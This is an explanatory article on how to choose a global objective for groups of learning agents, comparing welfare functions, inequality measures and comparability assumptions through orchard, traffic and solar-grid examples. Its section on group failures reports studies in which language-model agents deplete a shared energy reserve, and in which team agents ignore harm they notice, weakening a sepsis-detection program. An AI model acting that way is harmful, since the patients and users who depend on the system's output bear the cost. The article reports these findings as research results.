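# Choosing a global objective for a group of learning agents: welfare, inequality, goal states and desired joint behaviour

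## What is a global objective, and what can it depend on?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several programs, called agents, learning by trial and error in one environment. The agents may be self-driving cars on one road network, controllers that draw on one electricity store, or characters in a simulated orchard. Each agent usually has its own score to raise, its local objective. A designer responsible for the whole system also needs a score for the group, the global objective. No choice of global objective is neutral, because there are several reasonable ones, and optimising them leads to different behaviour even in problems small enough to fit in a table.

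### Agents, rewards and kinds of game

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The environment has a state, such as the position of every agent and every apple. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, often of only part of the state, and chooses an action. The joint action is the list of all the agents' actions, and the joint observation is the list of their observations. The state and the joint action determine each agent's numerical reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, and the joint policy is made up of all the agents' policies.

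Over an episode of $T$ steps, agent $i$ collects the return

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that they count for less. The local objective is normally the expected return. Some papers write it as a loss to minimise, which changes only the sign.

Because each reward depends on the joint action, what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another feasible outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. A Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-dominated, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), two agents each cooperate or defect.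 They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it. Garrido-Merchán points out that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium therefore settles for a total reward of 2 when 6 was available.

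How much the choice of global objective matters depends on the kind of game:

- In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward. That common reward is the obvious global objective, unless the designer cares about something the reward leaves out.
- In a zero-sum game the agents' rewards always add up to zero. The total is the same whatever the agents do, so it cannot rank their behaviour.
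- In a mixed-motive game the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Behaviour changes both the total reward and its division, and a designer has to decide how to weigh the two.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, and so are most problems with shared roads, fisheries or power supplies.

### Good individual objectives, bad group results

A designer who gives every agent a sensible goal of its own still needs a global objective. Braess's paradox, a result about road networks, shows why. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example in which four drivers travel from S to E, either through A or through B. The travel time on roads S–A and B–E is ten minutes multiplied by the number of cars on the road, while A–E and S–B always take 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45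 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it, going S–A–B–E, needs only 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. The other drivers have the same reason to switch, and once all four have done so, each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85, so nobody does. Every car drives perfectly and has a harmless goal, yet the old split, which is still physically possible, Pareto-dominates the new equilibrium.

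Recent experiments with language models also show group failures, although not all of these failures have this structure. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) placed four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) around a shared energy reserve that replenishes itself. They told each copy to keep its own electricity service running, and the copies could not communicate. All three model families preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum replenishment rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the reserve fell below the level at which it replenishes fastest within five to seven rounds, and the agents' own service later suffered.

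In calculations for the same conditions, the reserve lasted both when a planner maximised the whole group's service and when each agent maximised only its own but gave enough weight to later rounds. So selfishness alone, which explains the outcome in the road network, does not explain why the models depleted the reserve; they acted as if later rounds mattered little.

Shared goals do not remove the problem either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a project manager agent and eight coder agents, all running on the same model, build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The task included a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.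 With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned modules, even when they saw harm that a lone agent would have fixed. The most reliable remedy was to write down the whole system's safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them.

Such results show that testing agents one at a time reveals little about the group. To judge the group, someone has to state what it is for. The results do not prove, however, that perfectly aligned agents make bad groups. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews other experiments on groups of aligned agents and notes that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

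### Rewards, observations or actions

A global objective is a function that scores the behaviour of the whole group. The designer wants the score to be high, or low if the function is a loss. At most, it can depend on the complete record of what happened. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) defines a "social metric" as any function that takes an episode, meaning the observations and actions of all agents from start to finish, and returns a real number. The paper trains a reward model on comparisons of whole episodes. Older work uses the term "world utility". In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, world utility is a function of the state of all components of the system across all time, and each learning agent has a separate "private utility" to increase. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*,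 a discounted sum of rewards, the standard target in reinforcement learning, is one special case.

In practice designers use much less than the complete record. Kwon and colleagues suggest sorting global objectives by their input:

- Functions of the agents' rewards, $g(R_1, \dots, R_N)$. Total welfare and inequality belong here.
- Functions of the joint observations, $g(o_1, \dots, o_N)$. The designer names a goal state, such as a clean river, and scores how closely the world matches it.
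- Functions of the joint actions, $g(a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The designer names a desired behaviour, such as taking turns, and scores how closely the agents follow it.

The division appears in their paper as a short remark about future research. Its categories overlap, because the environment computes rewards from states and actions, so every function of rewards is indirectly a function of states and actions too. The categories differ in the information needed to compute the score. If two outcomes give every agent the same reward, every reward-based objective scores them equally, even if the state of the river or the work the agents did was different.

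Some designers want that restriction. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, call it the welfarist viewpoint and state a theorem about it. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, and a rule ranks them for every possible set of individual costs. Suppose the rule also ranks an outcome higher when it is better for everyone, compares any two outcomes without regard to a third, and is robust to small errors in the costs. Then some continuous function of the individual costs reproduces the entire ranking, and no other fact about the outcomes matters, so a designer who cares about the river for its own sake is rejecting this framework.

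Kwon and colleagues use more than one kind of objective in their experiments. For the road network, they try total commute time and the inequality of commute times, which are both functions of the drivers' losses. They also try carbon emissions, computed as the number of cars on each route minus the number of trees planted along it, with a floor of zero. This objective depends on the drivers' actions, which are the routes they choose, and not on their commute times. Designers can also add different kinds of objectives together, such as commute time and emissions.

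### One orchard, four plans

A simplified version of Cleanup, a simulated game, illustrates the differences. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the game to represent a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up something to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Agents earn reward by picking apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river. Beyond a threshold they stop growing, so some agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river.

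Suppose two agents, A and B, share such an orchard and can follow one of four plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Who does what | Reward of A, B | Sum | Product | Minimum | Equality | River at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | B cleans nearly all day, A picks | 10, 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.59 | Clean enough |
| P2 | B does most of the cleaning, A some | 7, 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 | 0.80 | Clean enough |
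| P3 | A and B take turns | 4, 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 1 | Clean enough |
| P4 | Both clean all day | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Spotless |

The equality column shows 1 minus the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. For two agents, the index is the gap between their rewards divided by twice the sum of their rewards, so P1 scores 1 − 9/22, or about 0.59.

A designer who maximises the sum chooses P1, where the agents specialise and waste no time walking between river and orchard, but B does the work and gets almost nothing. Maximising the product leads to P2, because a low reward for either agent reduces the product. Maximising the minimum, which means caring only about the worst-off agent, leads to P3. All three objectives are functions of the same eight numbers. Using the sum or the minimum requires assuming that a point of reward for A is comparable with a point for B.

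Equality alone leaves P3 and P4 tied, although both agents get twice as much under P3. If the rewards in P3 were 5 and 4, equality would favour P4, even though both agents would still get less under it. Hall and colleagues give a parallel example with costs. One outcome has costs of 1 and 2 for the two agents, and another has a cost of 3 for each. The Gini index favours the second, although it is worse for both agents.

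The goal state "spotless river" selects P4, a plan that both P2 and P3 Pareto-dominate. This is a mistake if the river matters only because it feeds the orchard, but it may not be if a village downstream drinks from the river, since the two agents' rewards don't include the village's benefit. The target behaviour "take turns" selects P3, as the minimum does, but for a different reason. If turn-taking gave each agent only 2.5 because of all the walking, the minimum would select P2 and the target behaviour would still select P3.

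The objective ranks the plans, but getting two learning agents to follow the chosen one is a separate problem. As long as the river is clean enough, each agent does better by picking apples while the other cleans.

### The objective, the training reward and the reported metric

Papers on multi-agent learning use three kinds of score that are easy to confuse. The global objective expresses what the designer wants from the group. The training reward is the number that each agent's learning algorithm is designed to increase. A reported metric is what the researchers measure afterwards. One formula can serve as all three, but the three can also differ.

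Kwon and colleagues distinguish the global objective from the reward each agent trains on, using their own seven-agent version of Cleanup. In one group, which they call prosocial, every agent trains directly on the total reward of all seven. In another group, total reward is again the global objective, but each agent trains on a mixture of its own and others' rewards (reward sharing), and an algorithm adjusts the mixture during training. The prosocial agents harvested well, although two or three of them did all the cleaning, while the reward-sharing agents harvested poorly. The comparison has only three training runs per group, but it is enough to show that "we maximised welfare" does not fully describe an experiment, because it leaves out the reward each agent trained on.

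The collective-intelligence papers call a system "factored" when a change that raises one agent's private utility can never lower world utility. Private utilities can meet this condition even if they look quite different from world utility.

Reported metrics can also influence behaviour if the learner receives them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked language models to write a program that controls ten agents and to improve it over three rounds. The instruction was always to maximise reward per agent. In one condition, the model received only the average reward of its last program. In the other, it also received four group metrics, as information rather than as targets. In Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs reached an efficiency of 2.75 and an equality of 0.54 with the group metrics, compared with 1.79 and 0.13 without them.

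Gallego attributes the gain to an ambiguity in the reward. A low average reward can result from too little cleaning or too much, which need opposite corrections. The metrics distinguish the two because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game without that ambiguity, the same model did about equally well with or without the metrics.

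### Four metrics for shared-resource games

The metrics in that experiment come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Their game is a commons dilemma in which apples grow faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also hit one another with a beam that removes the target from play for 25 steps. The researchers introduced four metrics because they thought no single number could adequately track a group with mixed incentives.

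With $N$ agents, $T$ steps and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over episodes, efficiency is the total reward per time step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\right]$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini index of the returns:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}$$

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards:

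$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right], \qquad t_i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r_{i,t} > 0\right]$$

Peace is the average number of agents in play, where $I(o_{i,t})$ equals 1 if agent $i$ observes at step $t$ that it is in time-out, and 0 otherwise:

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(o_{i,t})\right]$$

Efficiency and equality depend only on the returns, so the orchard table is enough to rank the four plans by either measure. When episodes have equal length, efficiency gives the same ranking as the sum of the returns.

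Sustainability is also calculated from rewards, but it is the average time at which agents receive them. An agent that picks ten apples in the first ten steps has an average time of 5.5. An agent that picks one apple every hundred steps of a 1,000-step episode has the same return and an average of 550. The metric doesn't measure how much the agents collect, so it is a poor objective on its own. In Gathering, a simple learning algorithm that Gallego used as a baseline scored 508 on sustainability with an efficiency of 0.77, while the best language-model programs scored 503 with an efficiency of 4.59.

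Peace is the only one of the four metrics that depends on observations. It counts agents in time-out rather than shots, so shots that miss do not lower it. Published values are not always on the same scale. The formula above ranges from 0 to $N$, but Caftory and colleagues also divide by $N$, which gives a share between 0 and 1. With twelve agents, a peace of 10 on the first scale is 0.83 on the second.

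Equality lies between $1/N$ and 1 when returns are positive, but it can fall outside that range when some returns are negative. Returns of 3 and −2 give an equality of −1.5, because the total in the denominator is close to zero, and returns of −3 and −1 give 1.25, which is higher than the score for perfect equality. In the version of Cleanup that Gallego uses, an agent loses a point when it cleans and 50 points when a penalty beam hits it. The first programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for this version averaged −3.06 on equality.

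None of the four metrics depends directly on actions. Researchers who want to measure behaviour have added others. Du and colleagues list some of these, including turn-taking and the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup, although the amount of waste cleared describes the river more than the agents. Du and colleagues find little consensus on how to measure cooperation beyond the total return.

The metrics can also move in opposite directions within a single training run. In the experiments by Perolat and colleagues, each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. The agents did fairly well at first, while they were still acting almost at random. They then learned to harvest so quickly that they used up the apples and collected less than half as much as at the start. Later, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace fell steadily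 because the agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam. This left fewer agents in play at any moment, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

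## When can the agents' rewards be added up?

A welfare function combines the agents' rewards into one score, which a designer can use as the global objective. In the orchard, the sum, the product and the minimum each led to a different plan. A designer can choose among them on ethical grounds, but a welfare function is a poor target if its result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the rewards.

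Suppose the programmer had given agent B ten points per apple instead of one. B would behave as before, because any policy that maximises B's reward also maximises ten times that reward. The rewards of A and B would become 10 and 10 under P1 (B cleans, A picks), 7 and 30 under P2 (B does most of the cleaning), 4 and 40 under P3 (they take turns), and 2 and 20 under P4 (both clean all day). The sums would be 20, 37, 44 and 22, so a designer who maximises the sum would switch from P1 to P3. The products would be 100, 210, 160 and 40, each ten times its old value, so P2 would still have the highest product.

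The table repeats the exercise for other changes of scale. The fourth column shows the product of the agents' gains instead of their rewards. An agent's gain is its reward minus the reward it would get if nobody picked apples.

| Change to the scores | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest product of gains | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P1 | P2 | P2 | P3 |
| B's reward multiplied by 10 | P3 | P2 | P2 | P1 |
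| 10 added to B's reward | P1 | P1 | P2 | P1 |
| Square root of both rewards | P2 | P2 | P2 | P3 |

Adding a constant to B's reward doesn't change which option has the largest total reward, but multiplying B's reward by a constant can. The option with the highest minimum reward stays the same when both agents' rewards go through the same increasing function, but it can change when only B's reward does. Whether such changes are harmless depends on what the numbers mean. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, including which welfare functions are suitable in each case.

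### The welfarism theorem

The theorem behind the welfarist viewpoint comes from that field and explains why a designer might use a function of the rewards at all. Hall and colleagues state it for costs, and the exact version here uses rewards. Let $R_i(x)$ be agent $i$'s reward under outcome $x$, and call the reward functions of all agents together a profile. A rule takes any profile and returns a complete and consistent ranking of the outcomes, of which there are at least three. The theorem assumes three axioms:

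- Pareto: if every agent's reward is strictly higher under $x$ than under $y$, then $x$ ranks above $y$.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on the agents' rewards under $x$ and $y$.
- Continuity: if $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ for every profile in a converging sequence, it also does so for the profile at the limit.

Then there is a continuous function $W$ such that

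$$x \text{ ranks at least as high as } y \iff W(R_1(x), \dots, R_N(x)) \ge W(R_1(y), \dots, R_N(y)).$$

A fourth axiom, anonymity, is optional. It requires the ranking to stay the same if two agents swap reward functions. A designer may not want this when some agents have prior rights.

Continuity ensures that small measurement errors can flip a decision only between outcomes that are almost equally good. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) prove in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that a suitable form of continuity follows from each of the comparability assumptions described below, so a designer who makes one of them doesn't need to assume continuity separately.

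Independence is harder to satisfy. A designer worried about arbitrary scales might divide each agent's cost by its range, the gap between its highest and lowest cost over all feasible outcomes. Hall and colleagues show how this repair can go wrong. Two agents have costs of 2 and 4 under outcome $x$, 4 and 2 under $y$, and 3 and 3 under $z$. Both ranges are 2, so $x$ and $y$ tie with a normalised total of 3. If only $z$ changes, to costs of 1 and 8, the ranges grow to 3 and 6, and the totals become 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 for $x$ and 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3 for $y$. Outcome $x$ now wins, although the costs of $x$ and $y` have not changed. Someone could therefore sway the decision by altering an option that nobody intends to choose.

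Some economists still reject independence as an ethical requirement. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls it an unfortunate idea and traces it to the unreflective use of logical positivism in mid-twentieth-century welfare economics. Hall and colleagues allow designers to relax it if they do so deliberately and say what extra information they use.

### Four kinds of comparability

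Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies when a designer knows only how each agent orders the outcomes and can compare nothing across agents. In that case, no rule can respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one agent a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that more rules become available when some comparisons across agents are meaningful. Hall and colleagues describe four cases, each defined by the changes of scale that must leave the group's ranking of outcomes unchanged. In the table, $a$ and $a_i$ are positive, $\bar R$ is the average reward, and $x^\circ$ is a benchmark outcome.

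| What the designer can compare across agents | Changes that must not matter | Resulting welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, but only their order | The same increasing function applied to every $R_i$ | $\min_i R_i$, given an equity requirement |
| Nothing | $a_i R_i + b_i$ | $\prod_i [R_i(x) - R_i(x^\circ)]^{c_i}$, given a benchmark |
| Differences | $a R_i + b_i$ | $\sum_i c_i R_i$ |
| Levels and differences | $a R_i + b$ | $\bar R + g(R_1 - \bar R, \dots, R_N - \bar R)$ |

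**Ordinal levels.** The designer can tell which agent is worse off, but not by how much. A grid operator may be in this position if it can rank customers by how badly a restriction affects them but cannot quantify the harm. The three axioms and anonymity then leave only rules that depend on one position in the order, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off agent. Adding an equity requirement leaves only the worst-off rule. The requirement is that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse, as long as it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. In the orchard, moving from P1 to P2 takes A from 10 to 7 and B from 1 to 3, with A still ahead. A designer who maximised the best-off agent's reward would reject that move, which breaks the requirement.

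With **separate scales**, differences are meaningful for each agent alone, but nothing is comparable across agents. The three axioms then allow only dictatorship. To see why with two agents, suppose A prefers $x$ and B prefers $y$. Because both scales are arbitrary, stretching and shifting them can turn this conflict into any other conflict between A and B. A rule that follows A's preference once must therefore follow it in every conflict. If the designer also wants anonymity, no rule meets all the requirements.

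The designer can avoid this problem by relaxing independence slightly and letting the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome that is worse for every agent, such as a fallback policy or minimal service. This leads to the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over the benchmark. Shifting an agent's reward scale leaves its gains unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies every outcome's product by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking. In effect, the designer compares percentage changes in the agents' gains. Moving from P1 to P2 multiplies A's gain by 0.7 and B's by 3, which multiplies the product by 2.1, so the move is an improvement. Moving on to P3 multiplies the gains by 4/7 and 4/3, which multiplies the product by about 0.76, so the designer stays with P2.

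Shilov and colleagues apply this to irrigation. The value of water depends on crop, soil and season, and a regulator can't reliably compare it across farms. Let farmer $i$ have water rights $c_i$ and gain $q_i x_i$ from an amount $x_i$ of water, with no water as the benchmark. The designer maximises

$$\prod_i (q_i x_i)^{c_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = X.$$

Taking logarithms turns the unknown values $q_i$ into a constant, and the solution gives each farmer the share $c_i / \sum_j c_j$ of the total $X$. If two farmers have rights of 2 and 1, they split 90 units of water 60 to 30, whatever they grow. Many irrigation systems already divide water this way. Maximising the unweighted sum of the gains would send all 90 units to the farmer with the higher $q_i$.

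The benchmark still has to be chosen with care. If A could earn nothing outside the orchard and B could earn 2 points, their gains would be 7 and 1 under P2 and 4 and 2 under P3. The product of the gains would then be higher under P3 (8) than under P2 (7).

When the agents' rewards have common units, one more point for A counts as much as one more point for B, though their baselines may differ. The global objective is then a weighted sum of the rewards, and anonymity makes the weights equal. This suits a fleet of identical rooftop solar systems that all face the same electricity price.

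**Full comparability.** Both levels and differences are comparable, and the designer can combine the average with a term for inequality. The function $g$ must double when all deviations double, and a higher reward for any agent must raise the total score. One example is

$$W = (1-\gamma)\,\bar R + \gamma \min_i R_i, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

In the orchard, this gives $5.5 - 4.5\gamma$ for P1, $5 - 2\gamma$ for P2 and 4 for P3. P1 scores highest when $\gamma$ is below 0.2, P2 between 0.2 and 0.5, and P3 above 0.5. Even with full comparability, the designer therefore still has to make an ethical choice about how much inequality matters.

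A traffic example from Shilov and colleagues shows why it matters whether levels are comparable. Forty long-distance commuters join forty short-distance ones for the last part of the journey, which has a fast road and a slow road. If only differences in delay are comparable, it doesn't matter who gets the fast road, because the total delay is the same either way. If levels are comparable too, the designer can give the fast road to the long-distance commuters to make up for their earlier delay.

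Comparability also limits what a designer can report about the score. The sum is 11 for P1 and 10 for P2, so P1 looks 10% better. Adding 90 points to A's reward under every plan changes the sums to 101 and 100, so P1 looks only 1% better, although the choice is the same. Shilov and colleagues prove that ratios of scores are meaningful for the Nash product. For sums, only ratios of differences are meaningful, such as "moving from P4 to P1 gains 7/6 as much as moving from P4 to P2".

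### One solar grid, three allocations

Hall and colleagues illustrate the choice with curtailment, which means limiting how much solar power producers may feed into the grid. The numbers here are invented. A farm can supply 10 kW, a bakery 5 kW and a school 10 kW. The school is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt uses up twice as much of the grid's capacity, so the operator must satisfy

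$$x_{\text{farm}} + x_{\text{bakery}} + 2x_{\text{school}} \le 15.$$

| Rule | Farm | Bakery | School | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total curtailment | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Minimise the largest curtailment | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Maximise the product of accepted power | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Minimising total curtailment shuts the school off, because its power takes up the most capacity. Minimising the largest curtailment takes 5 kW from everyone, including the bakery, which has only 5 kW. Maximising the product leaves everyone with something, since a zero for any producer would make the product zero.

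Some laws require operators to maximise renewable generation, which favours the first allocation, while rules on non-discriminatory grid access favour equal curtailment. Maximising the product, which engineers call proportional fairness, protects producers from losing everything, which makes investment less risky.

Hall and colleagues connect the rules to comparability by assuming that each curtailed kilowatt costs producer $i$ an amount $\theta_i$. If the operator knows that the $\theta_i$ are equal, it can compare differences and minimise the total. If the $\theta_i$ are unknown and may differ, it should use the product, with full curtailment as the benchmark. If it can only rank the producers by how badly they are affected, it should protect the worst-off, which means equal curtailment when the $\theta_i$ are equal.

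A mistake about $\theta_i$ can be serious. If a kilowatt were worth three times as much to the school as to the others, the minimum-cost allocation would accept 7.5 kW from the school and shut off the farm and the bakery, but the allocation by product would stay the same. The choice of cost also affects the allocation that protects the worst-off. If cost were measured as the share of output lost instead of in kilowatts, each producer would keep three-sevenths of its output.

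Hall and colleagues found similar differences in a simulation of a server that sends video to three users over a wireless channel. Maximising the total frame rate gave all the power to the users with the most efficient connections. Maximising the product gave every user equal power, as long as no user had reached the maximum frame rate. Maximising the minimum pushed towards equal frame rates, however inefficient that was.

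### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum with an argument about risk, first published in 1955. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it step by step. The argument assumes that each agent evaluates lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, and that the group's ranking also follows expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto condition for lotteries: if two lotteries are equally good for every agent, they are equally good for the group, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for the group.

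Give each of two agents a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Let the group's utility be 0 when both agents get their worst and 1 when both get their best. Now take an outcome with utility $a$ for A and $b$ for B. Its group utility, $u$, follows in four steps:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, A and B both get this outcome, and on tails, both get their worst. This lottery is worth $u/2$ to the group.
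2. Toss a coin again, but now A gets its part of the outcome on heads and B gets its part on tails, while the other agent gets its worst. Each agent faces the same odds as before, so by the Pareto condition this lottery is also worth $u/2$.
3. Let $w_A$ be the group utility when A gets its best and B its worst. If B gets its worst for certain, only A's interests are at stake, so giving A its part of the outcome is as good as giving A a chance $a$ of its best. That is worth $a w_A$. The same reasoning for B gives $b w_B$.
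4. The second lottery is therefore worth $(a w_A + b w_B)/2$, and so $u = w_A a + w_B b$.

Mongin (1994) restates the theorem in the framework used for comparability classes, where a rule must handle many possible profiles. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, derive the common-units condition from utilities of Harsanyi's kind and use anonymity to make the weights equal. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights more directly. He held that someone who judges a society impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. He concluded that such a person's welfare function is "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals", in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*.

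Sen's main objection is that utility in this sense may not measure well-being. Utilities are derived from choices between lotteries, so they also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 if one person has 10 units and the other has none. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, even though total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that total well-being is what matters.

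One reply is that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, which would make utility proportional to well-being, apart from a constant. This is hard to accept because it implies that a 50–50 gamble between doubling one's well-being and losing it all is as good as keeping what one has. A second reply, from the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves, is that well-being may have no definite units, so we can reasonably use choices between lotteries to define them.

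An agent trained to maximise expected return already fits Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals, so a designer who accepts his other assumptions should maximise a weighted sum of expected returns. But the theorem does not fix the weights. Multiplying B's reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying B's weight by ten, so the theorem does not determine which of the two orchard results is right. Some of the other assumptions are also controversial, including the one about how the group should treat risk, which affects the order of averaging.

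### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, but he reached a different answer. Behind this "veil of ignorance", people don't know their social position, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would start from equal shares, since nobody could expect more or would accept less. They would then allow inequalities that made everyone better off, and so would judge a society by the position of its worst-off members.

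He compared this to the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. He thought the rule was reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown, gains above a secure minimum matter little, and some alternatives could turn out intolerably badly.

Harsanyi's impartial observer gives every position an equal probability and maximises the average instead. By that standard, Rawls's choosers are far too cautious. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and tried to defend the first without relying on the second.

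Another objection is that a tiny loss to the worst-off can block an enormous gain for everyone else. Rawls considered a case in which a billion dollars for the better-off depends on a penny for the worst-off. He answered that his principle applies to the basic structure of a society, where such cases don't arise because greater rewards for the better-off tend to help the worst-off too. That answer is weaker for engineered systems, where nothing rules out such trade-offs. In the solar example, protecting the worst-off reduced the total from 15 kW to 10 kW.

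### What does a learning agent's reward measure?

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that adding utilities requires comparable differences, while taking the minimum, which means finding the worst-off person, requires comparable levels. He also shows that comparable levels imply comparable differences when each person's utility has meaningful differences of its own. If A at each of two levels is exactly as well off as B at some corresponding level, the distance between the two levels must be the same for both, which gives a common unit. Learning agents' rewards have meaningful differences because the agents maximise averages. A designer who treats their reward levels as comparable has therefore accepted comparable differences too, and can't justify using the minimum by saying that only levels are comparable.

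Training alone doesn't show how one agent's rewards compare with another's. A learning algorithm uses rewards to find policies with a higher expected return. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to its return, doesn't change which policies are best for it. Training therefore only supports treating each agent's rewards as being on a separate scale. Any stronger assumption has to be based on what the designer knows about where the rewards came from.

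Full comparability is reasonable if every agent gets one point per apple and the designer cares about apples. It is also reasonable for minutes spent travelling, if the designer treats a minute as equally important for everyone. It is less clearly reasonable if the minutes stand for how much each driver minds the delay, because people value their time differently. Shilov and colleagues add that agents may exaggerate the costs they report, and that limiting comparisons can itself be a decision about fairness.

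Rewards learned from people's choices are harder to compare. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to train one system on the preferences of several groups. They learn a separate reward function for each group from its choices between pairs of options. In their model, the probability of choosing an option depends on the difference between the two options' rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change the predicted choices. A group that chooses more consistently also gets larger differences in its learned rewards, even if its preferences are no stronger. Adding up the rewards without normalising them may therefore give that group more weight.

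Their opening example also shows a limit of the sum. One group gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and an equally large group gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Every option has a sum of 1, so the sum does not favour B, the compromise. The product is 1/4 for B and 0 for A and C, so it selects B, as does the minimum. If the researchers pooled both groups' choices before learning a reward, the data would not distinguish the options.

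Other rewards are formulas that the designers wrote themselves. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to maximise the square root of the product of "user welfare" and "model welfare". User welfare was 50% answer quality, 20% a score for length and 30% a score for how long the reasoning took. Model welfare was 40% answer quality, 20% the length score and 40% a score for the format and quality of the model's strategic reasoning. The researchers chose a product so that neither side could be neglected, and higher scores went with higher ratings from users.

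Multiplying the two welfare scores makes it unnecessary to compare their overall scales. This still requires choosing a zero for each score and the percentages that weigh quality against speed within it. Calling the second score "welfare" doesn't show that the model has interests, because the score measures what the designers wanted from the model.

### When is a measured proxy good enough?

Designers often can't observe the true costs, so they have to use a measurable substitute, such as power exported or video frame rate. Agents may misreport their costs if asked directly. If the designer uses payments to keep them honest, a theorem by Kevin Roberts shows that, in the general case, the designer can use few objectives other than weighted sums.

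In Hall and colleagues' test, a measured proxy is consistent if it ranks outcomes in the same way as the true costs under every welfare function that the chosen comparability class allows. This holds if the proxy differs from the true costs only by a change of scale that is meaningless in that class. With common units, for example, the proxy may have the wrong zero point for each agent but must use the same unit for everyone. If the range of possible outcomes is rich enough, no other proxy is consistent under common units or full comparability.

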